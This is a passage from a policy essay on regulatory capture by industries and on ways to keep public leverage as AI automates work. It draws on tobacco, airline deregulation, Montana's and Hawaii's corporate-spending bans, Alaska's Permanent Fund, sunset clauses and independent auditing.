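Tobacco is a closer comparison, because its opponents had to impose limits on an industry that wanted none. They relied on courts, documents and state budgets, and how well these would work in an automated economy is a separate question. Even so, opponents of automation have a harder case to make. Cigarettes harmed the people who bought them, and the harm showed up in death records. The people harmed by automation, like the insurer's reviewers, are not the AI company's customers, and automation usually makes something cheaper for everyone else. A state could add up what it lost in income tax and paid in unemployment benefits, as Mississippi added up its hospital bills, but it would also need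 to show that the company had done something unlawful, and replacing a worker with software is usually legal.

### The captures nobody undid

These examples are all industries that lost, partly because such cases are more likely to become famous. Historians can describe tobacco's strategy in detail because lawsuits forced the companies to publish it. An industry that never faced such lawsuits would leave far less evidence, and might still have the rules that favour it. Well-known cases of regulatory capture therefore make it look more temporary than it is.

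Some favourable rules have lasted much longer. The US sugar programme dates from the 1930s and has survived repeated attempts at reform. The Jones Act of 1920 reserves shipping between American ports for ships built in the US and owned and mostly crewed by Americans. Economists have criticised it for decades, much as they criticised the airline rules, and it has outlived both the CAB and the ICC. Neither law's critics have had an example as persuasive as the $32 flight. It is debatable whether either law meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, since defenders cite farm incomes and national security.

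Passengers and economists could compare federally regulated airfares with cheaper fares within California and Texas only because the Civil Aeronautics Board did not set fares for flights within a state. Otherwise, economists would have had to argue from theory. State AI laws allow the same kind of comparison between places that require human review and places that don't, but a broad federal preemption law would end it.

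## Ways to interrupt the loop, and which of them depend on human labour

Past captures ended in several ways, and automation would weaken some of these routes much more than others.

| Route | Past case | Does it need employers or the state to depend on human work? |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and unrest | British unions after 1824, the Swing riots of 1830 | Strikes do. Riots work better if soldiers might refuse to shoot |
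| Wider voting rights | Britain in 1832, 1867 and 1884 | Often to win the vote, but not to use it |
| Courts and disclosure | American tobacco, 1994–1998 | Mostly no, though an employee leaked the documents |
| Rival firms | Liggett in tobacco, United in air travel | No |
| Expert evidence taken up by a politician | American airlines, 1975–1978 | No |

A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so automation weakens strikes more directly than the other ways to interrupt the loop. People without jobs can still riot, but the Swing riots helped bring about electoral reform mainly because voters feared a revolution, and automated police would reduce that fear.

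Governments have often extended the vote when they needed people's service. Britain gave it to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, and the US lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers for Vietnam. People don't need a job to use their vote, as American pensioners show. But Britain's reforms added previously excluded people to the electorate, whereas most adults in rich democracies can already vote, so opponents of automation would have to persuade existing voters.

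Mississippi could sue the tobacco companies over its hospital bills without anyone going on strike, but the evidence still depended partly on human labour. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who sorted documents for one company's lawyers, secretly copied thousands of pages. If AI had sorted the documents, no paralegal would have been there to copy them.

A firm can oppose the rest of its industry, as Liggett and United did, even if workers have no leverage. But firms only attack rules they dislike, and AI developers all gain when their customers automate.

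The airline case is the most encouraging for a world with less work, because economists and Senator Kennedy succeeded without relying on workers' leverage. Campaigners for human review would need to offer voters a benefit as attractive as a $32 flight.

### Disclosure and public funding

Some current proposals aim to regulate political money. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules and better enforcement of the rule that super PACs stay independent of candidates. Disclosure lets other people react to donations. For example, OpenAI employees could object to Greg Brockman's $25 million gift because they knew about it, and he then dropped plans to give more. But donors who dislike publicity can still give through a nonprofit.

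Disclosure can also endanger members of unpopular groups. For this reason, the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, did not have to give Alabama its membership list. A rule that covered only very large gifts would avoid most of the problem.

Public funding gives candidates another source of money. Since 2017, Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers to donate to candidates for city office, and the number of donors has risen several-fold. But vouchers don't limit anyone else's spending. Amazon put about $1.5 million into the city's 2019 elections, although most of the candidates it favoured lost. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when opponents outspent them, so public funding can't rise automatically to match a super PAC's spending.

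Candidates can also refuse donations, but not a super PAC's advertisements. At least 100 members of the next Congress have promised to turn down corporate PAC money, according to a campaign group cited in TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026).

### Montana's attempt to stop corporate spending

On 3 November 2026, Montana's voters approved Initiative 194 by 65% to 34%. The initiative takes away corporations' power to spend money on elections. Its supporters rely on an old doctrine that corporations are "creatures of state law", as Buchanan (2026) reports in *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*. They argue that *Citizens United* protected corporate speech but never required a state to give corporations the power to spend on politics. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose paper partly inspired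 the initiative, said nobody had yet challenged a state's authority to withhold that power.

Montana's voters banned corporate election spending in 1912, when copper companies dominated the state's politics, and the ban lasted until the Supreme Court overturned it a century later. The best evidence that such bans matter comes from the states that lost theirs because of *Citizens United*. The economists Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared these states with others and found that Republicans' chances of winning state House seats rose by about four percentage points where bans had ended. This suggests that the money affected who won, but it doesn't show how much the money changed the laws the winners passed.

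The new ban may not survive a lawsuit that several conservative groups and the Montana Republican Party filed 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. They argue that the ban violates free speech and is too vague to follow. The state's attorney general won't defend it (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), and the initiative's sponsors have asked to defend it themselves (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Unless a court blocks it, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

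Hawaii passed a similar law in May, due to take effect in July 2027. Holtzman Vogel's *Hawaii Governor Signs First-of-Its-Kind Legislation to Circumvent Citizens United; Legal Challenges Expected* notes that the state's attorney general had warned the law was probably unconstitutional. The law firm argues that a state can't separate a corporation's powers from the speech rights of the people who form it. Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026) reports that one judge is handling both lawsuits against the law and, as of 13 November, had not ruled on either request to block it.

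Even if the courts uphold these laws, much of the money in the loop will be unaffected, because the laws cover elections but not lobbying and leave individuals free to spend. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave Leading the Future $75 million. Montana's ban also covers unions and nonprofits, so it would stop some of the industry's opponents from spending on elections while the industry's richest owners could keep doing so.

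### Rules that expire

If a rule has an expiry date, the industry that wants it has to win it again each time it expires. If the repeal of human review lapsed after five years, the insurer would need a new law to keep it, and the reviewers' union would only have to block that law.

The insurer would probably still think a rule that expires after five years worth fighting for. Five years without the reviewers saves it $18 million, or $90 for each dollar of a $200,000 campaign. Congress kept extending bonus depreciation despite its expiry dates, and made it permanent in 2025. Regular renewals also give legislators a reason to keep asking the industry for donations.

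An expiry date on a rule that limits industry can harm the public, because the rule ends if legislators do nothing. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed this way in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it.

A renewal requirement works best when the powerful side loses if the law lapses. After 1689, the English Parliament authorised army discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted a disciplined army had to keep calling Parliament. An exemption from human review could work the same way, provided some reviewers remained. The law could require the insurer to keep people checking a small sample of refusals while the exemption lasts.

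### Evaluators whom the industry doesn't pay

Legislators deciding whether to renew a rule need to know what effects it has had, and companies often hold the evidence. If companies also choose and pay the evaluators, a harsh evaluator may lose business.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment to test a different system. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors in the old system often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors in the new system reported more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less.

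A levy on AI developers could pay for a similar fund. Finding experts independent of the industry would be harder than securing independent funding, because many people who can judge an AI system have worked for a developer or hope to. A government could also cut the fund if it disliked the findings.

### Funds that pay citizens

Another approach is to let the profits grow and give the public a share. Alaska has saved part of its oil income in a public fund since the 1970s and paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026) puts the total paid at close to $32 billion, or about $54,000 for someone who received every payment.

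Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend followed a formula from 1983 to 2015. According to McCabe's *How does the PFD belong to you?*, Governor Bill Walker cut it from about $2,052 to $1,022 in 2016, when oil prices were low. The state Supreme Court later held that legislators need not follow the formula and that the dividend must compete with other spending for funds (Alaska Senate, *Protecting the Permanent Fund and Following the Law*).

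Alaska's 2026 dividend was $1,200, well below the roughly $3,900 the formula would have paid, according to *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026). Keithley, who campaigns for full dividends, calculates that the state kept about $1.8 billion by paying the smaller amount.

Alaska's politicians have diverted money from the dividend but not from the fund's principal, which the state constitution protects. The fund was worth $83 billion in 2025 and normally pays for 50–60% of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire. Norway's fund pays for public services instead of sending people cheques. Since 2001, its governments have followed a rule that limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return, currently about 3% a year. The constitution doesn't require this, but the main parties have broadly kept to the rule. Both funds show that democracies can protect savings from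 politicians, though Alaska's cuts to the dividend suggest that payments to citizens are much less secure.

A fund of AI shares would start small. The half of OpenAI and Anthropic that Senator Sanders wants the public to own would be worth about $2,900 per American, and a 4% annual payout would be less than $120 per person. Alaska's fund, by comparison, holds about $112,000 per resident. AI shares could replace wages only if the companies became worth many times more. Public ownership would also give the government a reason to protect the companies' profits, as the tobacco settlement gave the states a reason to protect Philip Morris.

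### Whether payments make people dependent

Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution can move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government collects money from AI and hands it out, people lose the influence they had when it relied on taxes on their wages, and the government gains influence over them through the payments.

People often reply that voters defend benefits they already receive. In 2017, Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency but failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which had given millions of people health insurance. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaskans opposed spending some of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings on government. Alaskan candidates still promise bigger dividends in election years, as Persily (2026) complains in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*. Since 2020, legislators have also approved larger dividends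 in election years.

Yet in 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised full dividends, and the legislature still didn't pay them. In 2026 a House committee backed a dividend of roughly $3,800, while Senate leaders still wanted $1,000 (KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026)). Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the programme with a final $10,000 payment (Stone's *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026)). The federal government sent monthly payments for about 60 million children in 2021, but Congress let them lapse after six months.

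The difference may lie in what happens if legislators do nothing. Ending the health law required a new act, but the child payments needed renewal and Alaska's dividend needs approval every year. Voters seem better at stopping a cut than at forcing a payment, so a benefit that continues automatically should be safer. Equal payments to everyone would also make it harder for officials to punish critics. Shares in people's own names would offer more protection, since a government would have to confiscate them, but poor households might sell them. Many Russians quickly sold the privatisation vouchers they received in the 1990s.

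The reply is therefore only partly convincing. These voters also lived in economies that needed most people's work, so their success in defending benefits may not carry over to one that doesn't. *The Intelligence Curse* warns against relying on any long-term arrangement in which people have no power, however comfortable it is. It recommends technologies that keep people economically useful, and notes that technology has shifted power before, since scarce bronze weapons favoured a small warrior elite while iron could arm large armies. Technologies that keep people useful would preserve more of their leverage than a dividend would, but only if people can still add something to what AI does alone.

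### Guarantees that don't depend on a job

Legal guarantees can protect people's influence without protecting their jobs. Examples include a constitutional right to a basic income, health insurance that doesn't come from an employer, and a right to challenge an automated decision in court. In the tipping-point model, these guarantees raise the leverage people keep when machines do all the work.

Illinois's constitution forbids the state from reducing public employees' pension benefits. The legislature cut them anyway in 2013 because of a severe budget shortfall, and in 2015 the state's Supreme Court unanimously struck down the cuts. The state still had to pay retirees whose work it no longer needed. In 2017, Alaska's Supreme Court allowed the dividend cut because Alaska's constitution contained no similar guarantee.

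Such a strong guarantee is hard to change if it turns out to be too expensive. It also works only if officials enforce it. For decades, officials in the American South prevented most Black citizens from using their constitutional right to vote.

### Whether there is time

The slow routes took decades, measured here from the first clear evidence or official recognition of the problem.

| Problem | First evidence or recognition | Effective response | Gap |
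|---|---|---|---|
| Children's work in British textile mills | 1802, in a law with little enforcement | 1833 | 31 years |
| High American air fares | 1965, in comparisons with California | 1978 | 13 years |
| Harm from smoking | 1950, in strong medical studies | 1998 settlement, 2009 law | 48 or 59 years |

By some measures, American AI revenue more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. If it doubled every year, it would grow eightfold in three years, which is how long it took to get from Kennedy's hearings to the airline law. Revenue doesn't measure how many workers AI can replace, and such growth can't continue for long. Still, a response that takes 30 years would probably arrive in a very different economy.

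Legislatures have sometimes acted faster on AI. California's limit on automated refusals of medical treatment took effect 25 months after ChatGPT's release, and Illinois banned AI therapy seven months later. But these laws are narrow, and broader ones face longer fights. Moore expects the dispute over Montana's law to take months or years.

The slowest reforms therefore need to start first. A constitutional guarantee should be easier to win while strikes still hurt employers and taxes on wages still fund the government. Legislators can also decide on a response in advance. American unemployment insurance extends payments automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes certain levels. A law could likewise increase payments to citizens if the labour share fell below a chosen figure, without another vote.

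Automatic rules depend on trustworthy statistics. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. A government that wanted to avoid a costly payment would have a similar reason to interfere.

### Early warning signs

One useful measure would be how often bills that the AI industry supports pass when polls show that most people oppose them. Researchers should publish the list of bills before the votes, so that they can't choose cases to fit the result.

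Small numbers would make this measure noisy. If the industry normally won two of every ten such bills, it would still win four or more out of ten about one time in eight by chance. Researchers should also track strict AI bills that legislators abandon before a vote, perhaps for fear of a super PAC.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. They also suggest tracking AI's role in lobbying and the complexity of new laws, since people can't easily contest laws they don't understand. A rise in any of these could mean people are losing influence, or only that they are using better tools.

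Measuring workers' leverage directly would be more revealing. Researchers could track how much output an employer loses per day of a strike and how much government revenue comes from wages. If both fell while industry-backed bills succeeded more often against public opinion, that would be a much stronger warning than a record low in the labour share.

Regulators could also test whether people can resume work that has been automated. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, after nearly a decade without it, partly because the navy worried about relying on GPS. An insurer could switch off its claims system for one day a year and count how many refusals its staff could still review.
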